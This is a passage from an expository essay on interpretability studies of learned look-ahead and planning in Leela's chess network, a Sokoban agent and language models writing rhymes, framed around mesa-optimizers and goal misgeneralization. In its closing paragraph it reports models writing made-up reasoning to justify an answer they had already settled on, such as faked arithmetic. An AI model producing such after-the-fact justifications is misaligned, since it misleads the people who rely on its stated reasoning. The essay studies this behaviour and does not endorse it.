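Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, and N_total is the number of tries for all moves combined. The factor c grows slowly during the search, but this example sets it to 2. After 100 tries, a quiet move with Q = 0.1, P = 50% and 80 tries gets 0.22. A sacrifice with Q = 0.9, P = 5% and 4 tries gets 1.1, so the search tries it next. A high value can make up for a low probability from the policy.

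When the search stops, the share of tries that went to each move becomes the policy's training target. If one move got 600 of 800 tries, training pushes the policy toward giving it 75%. In this style of training, a network usually guides the games that produce its own later data, so its outputs affect what it learns from. But the version that researchers have studied most closely learned from searches guided by an earlier network, according to *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024). It was therefore trained as a predictor, even though people use it to play.

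The network is also a strong player without the outer search. It has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess when it chooses each move in one pass through its 15 layers. This doesn't show that it searches internally, because a network can learn to match the results of a search without running one, which Millidge would call amortised optimization.

### A future move inside the network

Leela's network is a transformer with one input token for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only the final vectors for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network would also store information about later moves at the squares those moves involve.

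The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They threw out those that a smaller Leela network could solve, since simple rules of thumb might be enough for them, and kept about 22,500 that the larger network solved. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. Counting both players' moves, h4 is the target square of the third move.

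To find out whether the network uses information stored on h4, they used a method called activation patching:

1. Make a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that alters the larger network's choice but hardly affects the smaller network.
2. Run the larger network on both boards.
3. Run it on the original board again, but replace the vector of one square in one layer with the vector from the changed board.
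4. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 had an average effect large enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential unrelated square in each puzzle had an average effect that would lower it only to 37%.

The researchers also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's target to the first move's target, where the network needs it to choose a move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that one connection to zero reduced the correct move's probability by at least as much as a fall from 50% to 18%. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A simple probe on the network identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy.

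The interventions show that the network uses the information, while the probe alone would show only that it is there. However, Jenner said in an interview with Filan (*Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, 2024) that the interventions had no effect in some puzzles. The evidence is also strongest for sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, compared with 47% before the selection.

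### One line of play or several

This is evidence of look-ahead, in which a represented future move influences the present one. Search also requires comparing lines of play, and Jenner and colleagues tested only one line in each puzzle. In a 2024 forum post of the same title, Jenner suspected that Leela does sometimes compare lines, but he also described how it could look ahead without doing so. It might follow one promising line and, if that line turned out badly, play a safe move it had not examined.

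He told Filan about an informal test on a few puzzles with two ways to force mate. Interfering with either one alone left the network's value estimate high, but interfering with both made it fall. This would happen if the network took the better of two options, though the researchers never tested it systematically.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied alternative lines of play more systematically, using 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Some of this effect is automatic, because the two probabilities add up to nearly one and anything that weakens one move strengthens the other. But the patched square was one that the line would reach only later, so the expected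 continuation of that line affects which first move the network prefers.

Cruz also found traces of moves further ahead. A probe could recover the seventh move (the player's own fourth) better than chance, but far from reliably. The attention head in layer 12 seemed to carry information from the fifth and seventh moves as well as the third, and it responded more to the pattern of captures than to how far ahead a move was. This suggests that the network reuses one mechanism at different depths. Cruz still concluded that the experiments couldn't settle whether the network was planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

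A critic commenting on Jenner's post suggested that the network might have learned a pattern instead of looking ahead. For example, it might have learned that moving a knight to g6 tends to win when the king is on h8 and a rook can reach h4, unless a piece can block the rook. Patching h4 would disrupt this pattern as well as look-ahead. Unlike look-ahead, the pattern would fail if the opponent had a defense that never appeared in training.

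The critic later tested the network on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with only one winning move. If the network chooses a move because it has found a forced mate, its value output should show a near-certain win. The network chose the right move in slightly more than half of the problems, but its estimated chance of winning averaged only about 40% for the mates it solved, compared with about 30% for those it missed. It was also more likely to solve the longer mates, although these should be harder to calculate. One of the paper's authors replied that the problems were so hard that many of the correct moves were probably lucky. The critic accepted that a mixture of patterns and occasional look-ahead would also fit the results.

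They disagreed partly because there is no sharp line between a very general pattern and a narrow algorithm. For the question of mesa-objectives, it matters more that none of these experiments identifies a score. Jenner thought Leela could search without representing the goal of winning anywhere, and that it was unlikely to contain a search whose target someone could replace. He also wrote that he couldn't have determined from the results whether the network was trying to win or pursuing something that usually goes along with winning.

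### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues found that even when the look-ahead leads to the right move, the network may not play it. They adapted a technique called the logit lens, which switches off everything the later layers would add and reads out the policy as it stands. This gives a complete set of move probabilities after every layer. In one puzzle, a queen sacrifice forces mate on the next move:

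| Policy read after | Queen sacrifice on f1 | Queen back to c8 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 | 59% | 0.04% |
| Layer 12 | 88% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 31% | 2.4% |
| Final layer | 6% | 37% |

The researchers call such cases forgotten puzzles. Using the same kind of selection as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of them, along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. They also required the full network to find the rest of the winning line once given the first move. Of the forgotten solutions, 87% involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of the forgotten puzzles the network plays a quiet move instead.

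The look-ahead seems to work as usual on forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on them, the third move's target square was again unusually important, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In the example, cutting the single connection in layer 12 reduced the probability of the sacrifice from 5.8% to 1.0%. So the look-ahead still supported the right move in the final output, but something else outweighed it.

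It is less clear how often the intermediate solution depends on look-ahead. The researchers examined puzzles in which patching revealed look-ahead and the second-to-last layer still ranked the right move first. Cutting the connection removed the move from first place in 30% of these puzzles. In the other 70%, the network may have used other connections, or the move may have had enough support without any look-ahead.

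In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network's value output also gives a better chance of winning after the forgotten solution than after the move the network chose. But the researchers got this figure by making each move on the board and running the network again, so the network did not have both estimates when it chose. In one puzzle, it estimated its chance of winning at 20% before the move and 99.5% after the correct rook sacrifice. A low estimate before the move, which the critic took as a sign that the network had not found the win, can therefore occur even when an intermediate layer already ranks the solution first.

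### What overrides the solution

Sandmann and colleagues suspected learned caution. They took measures of king safety and threats from an older version of the chess program Stockfish and calculated how much each layer's preferred moves would change them. If c is such a measure and π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m, the layer's preference is

$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(\text{after } m) - c(\text{before})\big]$$

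Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's own king safety by 40 points and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives the sacrifice 80% probability and the quiet move 20% has a preference of −30, and one that reverses them has a preference of 0. Across many positions, the late layers shifted from attacking moves toward safer ones.

To test whether this shift causes the forgetting, the researchers calculated a change to the network's internal state that would reduce the weight the network gives to the opponent's threats, and added it after layer 13, just before the final layer. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.5%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost.

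Caution is a good explanation for many of the failures, although the researchers haven't found the exact mechanism. Pushing the network toward aggression helped much more than random changes to its internal state, and more than we would expect if the intervention only favored captures, checks or sacrifices. But since most puzzle solutions are aggressive, the intervention might help even when caution had not displaced a solution. With it, the network did solve 34% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before.

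The training target doesn't seem to explain the forgetting, even though the policy learns to match a search and not to solve puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search from the training procedure on each forgotten puzzle. On average, 93.1% of its tries went to the correct move, which was the most-tried move in 99.4% of the puzzles. So if these positions had occurred in training, the loss would have penalized the network for forgetting.

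The final layer still improves the policy overall. Its average loss against the search results is higher than the second-to-last layer's on forgotten puzzles (2.22 against 1.72), but lower on solved ones (0.52 against 1.03). Across both sets combined, the final layer reduces the average loss by about 0.23. It also raises the policy's rating in a tournament between layers from 1670 to 2268. Caution usually helps, which would explain why training preserves it even though it is wrong in some unusual positions.

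### A search that does not decide

Finding a search inside a network doesn't show that the search's criterion determines the output. Suppose researchers found a complete internal search in Leela and worked out that it ranked moves by whether they lead to mate. They would predict the queen sacrifice, but Leela would move its queen back to c8. The argument that search is enough for a mesa-objective begins with the claim that a searching network outputs the candidate it scores highest, so researchers have to test that claim by checking what the later layers do with the search's result.

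A defender could reply that the network's real score is the final number it gives each move, to which look-ahead and caution both contribute. But that score always determines the move only because it is defined as whatever does so, a standard that ordinary image classifiers would also meet.

The forgotten puzzles also don't fit neatly into either kind of failure under distribution shift, capability failure or goal misgeneralization. The network can continue the winning line, and its intermediate layers ranked the first move highest, so it hardly lacks the capability. In that respect its caution resembles goal misgeneralization. But the caution comes after the look-ahead and may be just a habit of lowering the scores of risky moves. Wentworth proposed changing the target of an internal search, but such a habit could still override the new result.

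Extra search outside the network corrects most of the mistakes. The full program plays the correct move in 54% of the forgotten puzzles when it can evaluate only 8 positions, and in 99% when it can evaluate 2,048. Search helps because the network's value estimates are mostly right in these puzzles, while its policy is too cautious. If the value estimates had favored the wrong moves, more search would have led the program to choose those moves more often. A predictor that people use without an outer search doesn't get this correction.

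### A Sokoban network that grows its plans

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a more complete planning process in a network that acts from the start. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to solve. The network learned by reinforcement learning, without being given a search algorithm or examples of good plans. It received a reward of 1 for putting a box on a target, −1 for pushing one off, 10 for solving the level and −0.1 for every step.

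The network runs its three layers three times before each move and keeps their internal state from one move to the next. That state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid over the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of these channels, which they named path channels, store planned movements. For example, a high number on a square in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the player will push it right. Some channels hold plans for the next ten or so steps and others hold later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times.

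To test these labels, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from earlier moves but let the network recompute what it could from the current picture. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, whereas erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference. By editing the channels for box and player movements, the researchers made the network take a different move of their choosing 88% of the time.

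Because the plan is so easy to read, they could also trace how the weights build it:

- **Extension.** The network starts short paths at the boxes and the targets, and lengthens them by about one square at a time until they meet. It extends a path straight ahead more strongly than around a corner.
- **Pruning.** Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path that has run into them and weaken it. This gives another route a chance to grow. When the researchers made those numbers positive in one level, the network planned a route through the wall.
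- **Winner-takes-all.** If a box could go in two directions, the channels for the two directions suppress each other until only the stronger one is left. When the researchers cut the connections between them, both plans stayed active.

The process has the parts that the 2019 definition requires. The partial paths are candidates, their activation strengths serve as scores, and the suppression selects among them. The network that solved mazes by filling in dead ends had no such competition between routes. The researchers found the same kinds of channels and connections in four other networks they trained separately.

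### Learned values without a cost for steps

Taufeeque and colleagues interpret the activation strengths as learned values, similar to estimates of how good it is to push a box in a given direction. A target strengthens the paths that lead to it, and an obstacle weakens them. If these values matched the reward, longer paths should also be weaker, because each step reduces the reward by 0.1. Taufeeque and colleagues found no such length penalty in the path channels.

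The network still usually takes the shorter path because the paths in its plans grow at about the same speed. A short path normally connects a box to a target first, then suppresses the others before they are complete.

The researchers tested this on a level with two routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7. They started the network with both routes already drawn in its internal state, each ending two squares from the target, so that the short route would not get there first. The network chose the long route, which reached the target with a stronger activation. When the long route instead ended three squares from the target and the short one two, the network chose the short one. The six extra squares would reduce the reward by about 0.6, which is small compared with the 10 for solving the level.

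The errors in the network's score and search seem to cancel out. The score ignores path length, but the search tends to find short paths first, so the network did well in training. Letting the network complete all its paths before choosing, an apparent improvement, could make it choose longer routes more often.

### Is it an agentic mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues say their work establishes that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. Their evidence that the network contains a learned planning process is strong, because they traced the process in the weights and checked important parts of it by intervention. The evidence for Leela, by contrast, mostly shows where information matters.

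It is less certain that they have found an objective that differs from the reward. The missing step cost is an error only if the activation strengths are the whole objective. If the objective is whatever the whole planning process favors, it includes a preference for short paths, which fails only when someone tampers with the internal state. The researchers also think the network's separate estimate of future reward probably counts the squares in its planned paths, so the step cost may be represented there.

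The same activations also serve as both plan and score. Raising one increases a path's score and makes the network more likely to follow that path, so an edit doesn't clearly change the score or the plan alone. Judged by whether the target can be separated from the planner, this is weaker evidence than a stored goal that someone could replace without changing the planner.

The account also doesn't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why slightly moving an obstacle sometimes changes its plan for no apparent reason. Both may depend on further criteria or just on rules of thumb.

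On levels larger than those in training, the failures that the researchers explain come from lost capability, not a wrong goal. The network solves zigzag levels up to 15 by 15 squares, but in larger ones its plans fade before they connect. Multiplying the weights that maintain the plans by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 by 25. Since strengthening the search was enough to solve these larger levels, the result suggests that the network's goal was already correct.

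### What acting adds to the evidence

Acting makes a plan easier to check. The Sokoban network stores a push many moves before making it, so researchers can compare the plan with what happens later. They also know exactly what the network was rewarded for, which is how they noticed the missing penalty for steps. Its paths concern changes its own moves will make, though only on a small board, so its criterion is closer to an objective about the world than the error of a fitted line is.

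The evidence for search in the Sokoban network comes from inside the network. Researchers could look for competing paths and a winner-takes-all mechanism in the same way if the network had learned to copy recorded solutions and never moved a box. They could compare its values with those solutions instead of with a reward.

The Sokoban network and Leela also differ in design, and chess is a much more complicated game, so comparing them doesn't show that acting produces clearer search. The Sokoban network repeats its layers and keeps its plans in memory, which makes a gradual search easier to run and observe. Training the same recurrent design once by reward and once on recorded solutions would better test whether acting matters.

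## Language models that prepare for words not yet written

Language models are first trained only to predict recorded text. Well before anyone could check, people argued about whether this training could produce an internal search. A 2020 forum post argued that it could, using OpenAI's GPT-3 as its example. The argument starts from beam search, a procedure that programmers sometimes add to a language model from outside. Beam search keeps several partial continuations of a text, extends each by a word, drops all but the most probable few, and repeats.

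A model that always picks the most likely next word can leave itself with no good way to continue, for example by ending a line of verse with "orange", which is very hard to rhyme. Beam search would find many ways to continue from "marigold" and few from "orange". If a poem in the training data uses "marigold", a model that looked ahead would have given that word a higher probability. Training on each such poem should therefore push the weights slightly toward looking ahead.

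### What look-ahead gains with "a" and "an"

Another participant suggested a simpler case. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word may be "a" or "an", and the choice depends on the noun that follows. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the noun is "accountant" 40% of the time, "bookkeeper" 35% and "treasurer" 25%. The right prediction adds up the nouns that take "an":

$$P(\text{an}) = \sum_{w} P(w)\cdot[\,w \text{ takes "an"}\,] = 0.40$$

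Some critics objected that a perfect next-word predictor gains nothing from look-ahead, because if we could expect look-ahead to improve its prediction, the prediction wasn't perfect. For example, if the correct probability of "an" is 40%, the predictor already assigns it 40%, and looking further ahead would only return the same number.

Others compared text to the weather, which no forecaster can predict far ahead. Writers tell readers things they couldn't have guessed, and the model isn't told who is writing. The sentence about financial records might continue with "usually underpaid", which contains no noun. If a model predicts each word correctly half the time, it gets five in a row right only about 3% of the time.

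The post's author replied that no real predictor is perfect. A model that based its prediction only on how common "a" and "an" are might give "an" a probability of 15%, and it could do better by predicting just one noun ahead. One critic conceded that computing the right probability in a single pass might sometimes involve something like beam search. Another doubted that training would first produce a good predictor and then add a search to it, since the gains are small and the search would require many weights.

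The example also shows that look-ahead for prediction differs from the search in a chess program. The average log loss depends on what the model does with the nouns it foresees:

| Method | Probability of "an" | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Use only how common each article is | 15% | 0.86 |
| Add up all the likely nouns | 40% | 0.67 |
| Pick the likeliest noun and trust it | 95% | 1.82 |

A model that looks ahead and commits to one continuation predicts the next word worse than a model that doesn't look ahead at all. Next-word training therefore rewards weighing several continuations together, whereas the 2019 definition of an optimizer requires selecting among them. The method in the post mixed the beam search's results with the ordinary prediction, which avoided the worst of the loss in accuracy.

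The post's author also thought a model might need only rules of thumb to choose between "a" and "an". "Financial records" could raise the probability of "an" directly, without any representation of "accountant". In a later informal test, GPT-3 preferred "a" before an orange predator from India, and was split 55 to 45 between "a" and "an" before an orange ape from Indonesia. GPT-3 seems to have inferred "tiger" and "orangutan", especially since many people write "a orangutan", but the two prompts differed in several other words that could also have affected the choice.

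### A rhyme chosen before the line

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They approximated parts of it with a network that is easier to interpret, whose units, called features, often respond to a single recognizable concept. They then changed those features in the original model to check their effects.

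Researchers prompted a model for a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", and the model wrote the second line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the second line tended to end in "habit", and the middle of the line changed to fit. Suppressing them at other positions in the text had no effect on the last word. The "rabbit" features also promoted features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like".

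The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. It did so even when the word ruined the rhyme. After a first line ending in "light", for example, injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green". So the model chooses a rhyme early and writes the line to lead up to it, and it does the same with an injected word.

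This is strong evidence of planning in the examples Lindsey and colleagues tested, but it's less clear how common such planning is. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the cases they present are successes.

### A stricter test

A model can represent a later word without using it to prepare the words in between. While reading "The capital of Texas is", it may already represent "Austin", but it doesn't need "Austin" to predict "is". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) therefore count a word as planned only if its representation causes the model both to output that word later (forward planning) and to write a context that leads to it (backward planning).

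Researchers tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences like the one about financial records. All the models were good at predicting "a", but only the largest was consistently good at "an", getting over 80% correct. The two smallest always predicted "a". Representing the planned word wasn't enough to get the word before it right. In a similar test with "is" and "are", models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could compute that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog".

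Switching off features for words such as "accountant" made correct predictions of "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where a model had failed to predict it. To test whether the "accountant" feature just happens to raise the output "an" directly, Hanna and Ameisen boosted it while holding all the other features fixed. The boost then hurt the prediction as often as it helped. The feature works largely through later features that promote the right article, as we would expect if the model prepares for the noun.

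In couplets, by contrast, the models mostly started the second line without much of a plan, then took the rhyme from the first line as they neared the end. When the researchers turned down the features for a line's rhyme and turned up those for another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But the new lines didn't lead to the new rhyme any better than the old lines did. When the researchers steered models toward particular words in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes built a suitable phrase, such as "in the night".

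Hanna and Ameisen suggest that next-word training gives a model little reason to plan backward. The training text supplies the article "an" even if the model fails to predict it, so the model never has to finish a sentence it has started badly. Reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs would make it continue from its own mistakes.

### Why studies of the same couplets disagree

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached the more generous conclusion that planning is universal in models with at least a billion parameters. They tested 23 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. To switch a model from one rhyme to another, such as from "sick" to "pain", they calculated the average difference in its internal state between first lines with each ending. When they added that difference to the model's internal state at a single position in a new poem, the models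 generally switched to the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

They also checked whether the words in the middle of the second line led up to the rhyme. They removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to finish what was left. For example, it might have to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" without being shown that the line should rhyme with "brick". All the models restored a word with the right rhyme more often than chance. In a second experiment, steering the models toward an answer such as "heart" instead of "eye" changed how often they wrote "a" or "an" before it.

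The two papers disagree partly because they use different criteria. Most of the steering by Maar and colleagues worked at the last word of the first line, and changing the model's record of that word is close to changing what it has read. A model that looks up the rhyme only near the end of the next line would also respond to that change. The completion test is better evidence of preparation, but a single well-chosen word just before the rhyme can be enough for a line to pass.

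In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested whether models store a plan at the line break or read the rhyme word instead. They trained probes on 1,000 couplets, tested them on 200 more, and found a good deal of information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. They then replaced the internal state at a single position with the state from a poem with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break, where a swap at layer 33 produced the other poem's rhyme 63% of the time. In the other models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the same swap did almost nothing, while swapping the state at the rhyme word worked throughout.

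In Gemma-3-27B, control passes from the rhyme word to the line break around layer 30, and five attention heads account for about 90% of the effect. The 63% is a rough figure, with a margin of 15 points either way, because the swaps used only five pairs of prompts. But Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma-3-27B. It worked in the older Gemma-2-9B too, which Ma and Rui didn't test. Size alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model stores a rhyme in advance.

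Planning is also unusually useful for rhyming. As a control, Ma and Rui tried to predict later words in ordinary text from a model's internal state. Eight words ahead, their probes did no better than a guess based on word frequencies, which supports the comparison with the weather. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) examined whether models compute information specifically for later words, or whether what helps with the present word also happens to help later. On a synthetic task, a transformer learned to compute information specifically for later use. On natural text, the second explanation fitted better, although this kind of preparation became more important in larger models.

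### Is the held word a goal?

The "green" experiment comes closest in these studies to showing a separate target in a language model. The researchers replaced the word the model held, "rabbit", with "green", and the rest of the line changed to lead to the new word. By the separability standard, "rabbit" arguably counts as the goal of the original line. But the prompt determines which word the model holds, and nothing suggests that the model still prefers "rabbit" when it writes another poem.

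It is less clear that the held word is a criterion in the 2019 sense. For that, the model would have to rank several possible continuations of the line by whether they reach "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced a more direct route, from "rabbit" to comparisons to "like". A model could learn many such associations and follow them without ever composing a second line for comparison. Similarly, anyone can change the target of the network that climbs trees from a given goal, but that network never ranks paths.

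The held word could instead result from an earlier selection, in which the model picks "rabbit" from the words that rhyme with "grab it", using a criterion something like "rhymes and makes sense after a carrot". The experiments fit this better, because "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, and removing one leads the model to choose the other. However, no one has isolated the features' strengths as scores or traced how the model chooses one word over the other, as researchers did for the Sokoban network's competing plans. Without such evidence, choosing "rabbit" could resemble an ordinary classifier choosing its strongest label.

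Evidence that models keep alternatives open is more general, but weaker. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed models' internal states into short codes and measured how much these codes revealed about different continuations. In path-finding tasks, the states kept information about correct routes that the model didn't go on to write. This doesn't show that the model scored those routes, and the researchers don't treat their measure as a direct measure of planning.

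Models also learn to work only a limited number of steps ahead in a single pass. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested this using graphs with several branches of equal length leading out from a center. Given the tip of one branch, the model had to name the first point on the path from the center to that tip, and training rewarded only the final answer. A small transformer trained from scratch learned to work through three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to work through five. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, managed seven when it was given examples but couldn't write out its reasoning. Models that could write out the steps solved 20-step graphs after only 20 training updates.

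The small transformer seemed to work backward from the tip, as the tree-climbing network did, so even seven steps of this kind needn't involve a search among alternatives. The ceiling also applies to discovering the method from final answers alone, since other researchers have trained small transformers to handle at least 15 steps by including easier problems. Ordinary text contains problems of many depths, so training on it may help more than Xu and colleagues' training did.

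### Models trained only on text

Many of these results come from models that were trained further after learning to predict text. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial assistant, and the main Qwen-3 models in Hanna and Ameisen's study had learned to follow instructions. These results can show that a transformer is able to prepare for later words, but not that it could learn to do so from next-word training alone.

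The best evidence on that point comes from Maar and colleagues, who tested both tuned models and their base versions, which have had no such further training. Steering also changed the base models' rhymes, and the models wrote lines that led up to those rhymes, although the effects were generally weaker. Steering at the line break worked in the base versions of Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-3-27B as well. Further training therefore seems to strengthen this preparation rather than create it.

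Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, came to the same view from a study of Gemma-2-2B. They counted a feature as planning if it pointed to a later word and suppressing it removed that word and changed both the next word and words in between. On the carrot couplet, the tuned model ended its line with "a crunchy habit", but no feature met this test, so they concluded that it had improvised. They also examined 60 short programming tasks that the tuned model could solve, and classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. The base model solved all 11 of the improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones.

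That difference is hard to interpret. The researchers had selected tasks that the tuned model solved, so the base model was bound to look worse, and the planned tasks may have been harder. Their test for planning may also be too easy to pass. In a task about computing tetrahedral numbers, the earliest "planning" feature for the 2 in the formula appeared at the word "find" in the instructions. The model reads from left to right and had apparently not yet read what it had to find, so a feature at that point can't be a plan for this particular formula, even if suppressing it makes the answer wrong.

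### What a wrong planning criterion would look like

Suppose a model chooses rhymes by spelling when it should choose them by sound. Both criteria work for most of the couplets it meets in training, but they come apart on some words:

| First line ends in | Plan by sound | Plan by spelling |
|---|---|---|
| "light" | "night" | "night" |
| "said" | "bed" | "paid" |
| "blood" | "mud" | "food" |

Goal misgeneralization would then be a fluent line that builds carefully to "paid" after a first line ending in "said". A line that ended on an unrelated word would be a capability failure. As with the maze network, the best evidence for a wrong criterion would be a single edit to the model's ranking that puts "bed" ahead of "paid" and also fixes "food". Even then, a defender could point out that poets sometimes rhyme by spelling, as with "love" and "move", and that a predictor should expect this.

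None of these studies reports a mistake of this kind. Qwen-3 models do often match only the vowel, rhyming "craze" with "page", as if their goal were only to match vowels. But Hanna and Ameisen found that the models represent a rhyme's vowel and its final consonant by separate features, so a model whose goal is a full rhyme could make the same error if it failed to keep track of the consonant.

Nainani and colleagues found plans with wrong targets in the base version of Gemma-2-2B. On a problem about tetrahedral numbers, the model prepared both for the 2 in the correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and for the minus sign in an incorrect one, 1 + 2(n − 1). Suppressing the minus sign made it write the correct formula. On another task, it prepared to write "max" when it should have sorted a list of digits. These look more like separate errors on particular problems than one wrong criterion applied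 to many. The tasks also involved no deliberate distribution shift.

Xu and colleagues did test fine-tuned models on problems with more steps than those in training, and the failures looked like lost capability. Most of the wrong answers were still points on the correct branch, but short of the target.

The most suggestive case is reasoning that a model makes up to fit an answer. A commenter under *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its work on Claude, compared faked arithmetic to the rhymes, since in both cases the model settles on an ending first and then produces steps that lead to it. Maar and colleagues also count it as planning when models nudged toward a wrong answer write explanations that justify it. Here the model plans competently toward a wrong target, as goal misgeneralization would require. But the target may come from the nudge in the prompt,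 and a predictor trained on many examples of people defending answers they had already settled on might continue the text in the same way.
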